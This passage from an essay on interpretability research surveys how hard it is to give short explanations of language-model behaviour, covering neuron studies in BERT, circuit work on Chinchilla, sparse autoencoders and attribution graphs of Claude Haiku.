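Researchers studying the language model BERT in 2021 thought they had found the kind of sentence that activates a certain neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. In 2023 DeepMind studied Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, it took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

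Not all of these bear on whether language models have short explanations. A saliency map that ignores the trained weights is a bad instrument, so we learn little about the network from its failure. The test of sparse autoencoders measured whether they could detect something the researchers had already defined, but their main use in explaining models is to find things nobody has defined. For example, researchers used one to find the "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment.

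The BERT result is more serious, and the table above shows the same problem on a larger scale. In Pythia-70m, 12% of weights seemed to have a short description when the descriptions were judged on the same text they were based on, but almost none passed the strictest check. Many early claims about single neurons were never tested that strictly.

The Chinchilla study raises two problems. Circuits take a lot of work to find, and the resulting explanations are incomplete. The work has since decreased. Gao and colleagues spent about one working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say that the main mechanism in a good graph is usually clear within an hour or two, though this excludes the time needed to train the replacement model and run the interventions. There has been less progress on incompleteness. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method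 would very likely miss computations that matter for safety.

According to Gao, all existing methods score "precisely zero" on the strongest tests that researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. One strict test is to write down when each feature should be active, compute its activity from that description alone, and see whether the model still works. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent according to an explanation, which should make no difference if the explanation is right. The zero means that nobody can yet replace a working part of a language model with a written explanation, as researchers did with the neurons of the network that adds modulo 113. Explanations can still be partly right despite this score, since the swap from Texas to California worked.

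Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the most serious safety failures.

### Disorder or missing tools?

Some of the graphs' omissions are clearly faults of the method. It takes the movement of information between tokens as given, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to some tokens and not others. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows roughly that Haiku answered "B" because of features active on option B, but not how the model picked out 1945. Similarly, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally". It omits a short mechanism that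 researchers had already understood in small models, where an attention head looks for the word that followed "Aunt" last time.

The error terms are harder to judge. Lindsey, Ameisen and their colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and it refused. The part of the graph covering the scrambled words was almost all error, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Larger replacements make smaller errors, which suggests that some of the missing mechanisms are rare features that the replacement had no room for. But larger replacements also split concepts into finer pieces. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

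A readable graph can also be simpler than the computation it represents. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a replacement model built layer by layer had a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapsed into one step. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature, their patched replacement model predicted the effect fairly well one layer later but much worse many layers later. Small errors accumulated, as they did in ARC's attempt to explain 16 neurons.

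Better tools may not make the explanations short, either. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the massive complexity behind even simple answers. Almost every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel, some competing. Gao and colleagues expect their own method to produce enormous circuits for complex behavior in capable models, and say such models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

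The parts of language models that researchers have explained look orderly. The features for Texas or for numbers ending in 6 have a stable role, they appear in other contexts, and changing them usually has the expected kind of effect. At least in these cases, the whole is hard to explain because it has so many partial mechanisms. But these cases are not a fair sample, because researchers found them with tools that can detect only orderly mechanisms. At present, researchers can often use the tools to explain why a model produced a particular token, and in very small models they can predict a failure that nobody has seen. They cannot estimate even roughly how much of a large model's behavior has an explanation of this kind.
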